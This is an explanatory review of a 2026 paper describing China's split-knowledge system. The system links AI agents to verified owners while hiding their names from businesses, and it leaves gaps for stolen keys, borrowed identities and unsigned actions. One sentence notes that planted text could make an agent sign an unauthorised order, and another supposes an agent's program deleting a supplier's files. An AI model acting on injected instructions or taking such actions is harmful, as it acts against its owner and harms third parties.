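*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system China has built that hides the name of an agent's owner from businesses but lets the state find it. The first author, He, founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and holds shares in the company that operates it. Several of the other authors work for institutions that run the system.

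1. A person proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, including by a face check. The service gives the State Information Center a reference number for that person but not their name.

2. The person links each agent to this verified identity. The agent keeps its own secret key, and the State Information Center issues a credential for the matching public key.

3. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents proof that a verified person stands behind it. The service keeps this proof. The agent can also sign its actions.

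4. If there is a legal case, an authority can compel the State Information Center to give up the reference number, then compel the ministry to match it to a name.

He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding, because no single organisation has the full connection between the agent and the person:

| Party | What it knows |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the person's name |
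| State Information Center | The reference number and the person's agents |
| A business the agent contacts | The agent's identifier and proof that it has a verified owner |
| A legal authority, after compelling both agencies | The agent and the person's name |

A thief who broke into one agency would get only half of the connection. But the halves are kept apart by how the agencies are organised, and no cryptography stops someone who has both from joining them. He et al. acknowledge that the Chinese state can compel both agencies. The system doesn't notify the person, and no single body can currently combine the agencies' logs to check for abuse.

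For companies, a government registry of organisations does the verification instead. Much of the information about them is already public, so the privacy protection matters mainly for individuals, such as a sole trader whose agent orders toner.

The published account predates the launch, which the operators had scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, and it contains no figures on use. It mixes working features with plans and recommendations:

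| Status | Features |
|---|---|
| Built and in internal testing | Agent credentials, signed actions, divided records, two-step tracing, and a way to block an owner's agents |
| Planned | Public launch, then reports on misuse and tracing where government rules allow |
| Recommended | An independent oversight body, regular reviews and expiry dates for tracing powers, and published tracing statistics |
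| Undecided | Which agencies may have agents blocked, and how an owner could appeal |

Linking an agent is voluntary under current law, although services can refuse agents that lack a credential.

### Framing, false owners and unsigned harm

He and colleagues say that nobody can frame an owner for an action the owner didn't authorise. The protection comes from the linking step. An attacker can't link an agent to someone else's identity without passing the ministry's checks, and can't sign as an agent without its key.

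That is a useful protection against invented owners, but the claim is too broad. He and colleagues exclude stolen keys and hacked devices from their analysis. A thief with the sole trader's agent key could order toner, and tracing would lead to the trader. Even without a theft, planted text could make the agent sign an order that its owner never authorised. In both cases the system would correctly identify the agent's owner, but the owner would need other evidence to show what happened.

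A fraudster could also pay or force someone to lend their identity. The face check happens only once per person, so the person who lent it could then link any number of agents. He and his colleagues accept that tracing would find the registered owner but might not find the person responsible. Helper agents can also share their parent's key, so a signature may identify a group of agents but not the one that acted.

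The system connects an action to an agent only if the agent signed it or presented its credential. He and his colleagues acknowledge that harm from other actions needs conventional evidence. If an agent's program deleted a supplier's files through an ordinary internet connection, investigators would have to rely on network records, witnesses and whatever remained on the machines. The agent's owner could not defeat a claim over the deleted files merely by pointing out that no signature exists.

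The toner supplier might have difficulty even with a signed order, because it couldn't look up the sole trader's name and would need a legal authority to start the trace. He and his colleagues include breach of contract among the problems tracing should help solve. Elsewhere they warn that tracing powers meant for serious crime could gradually spread to civil disputes. They don't say whether the authorities would trace an agent over an unpaid toner bill, which is a civil dispute.
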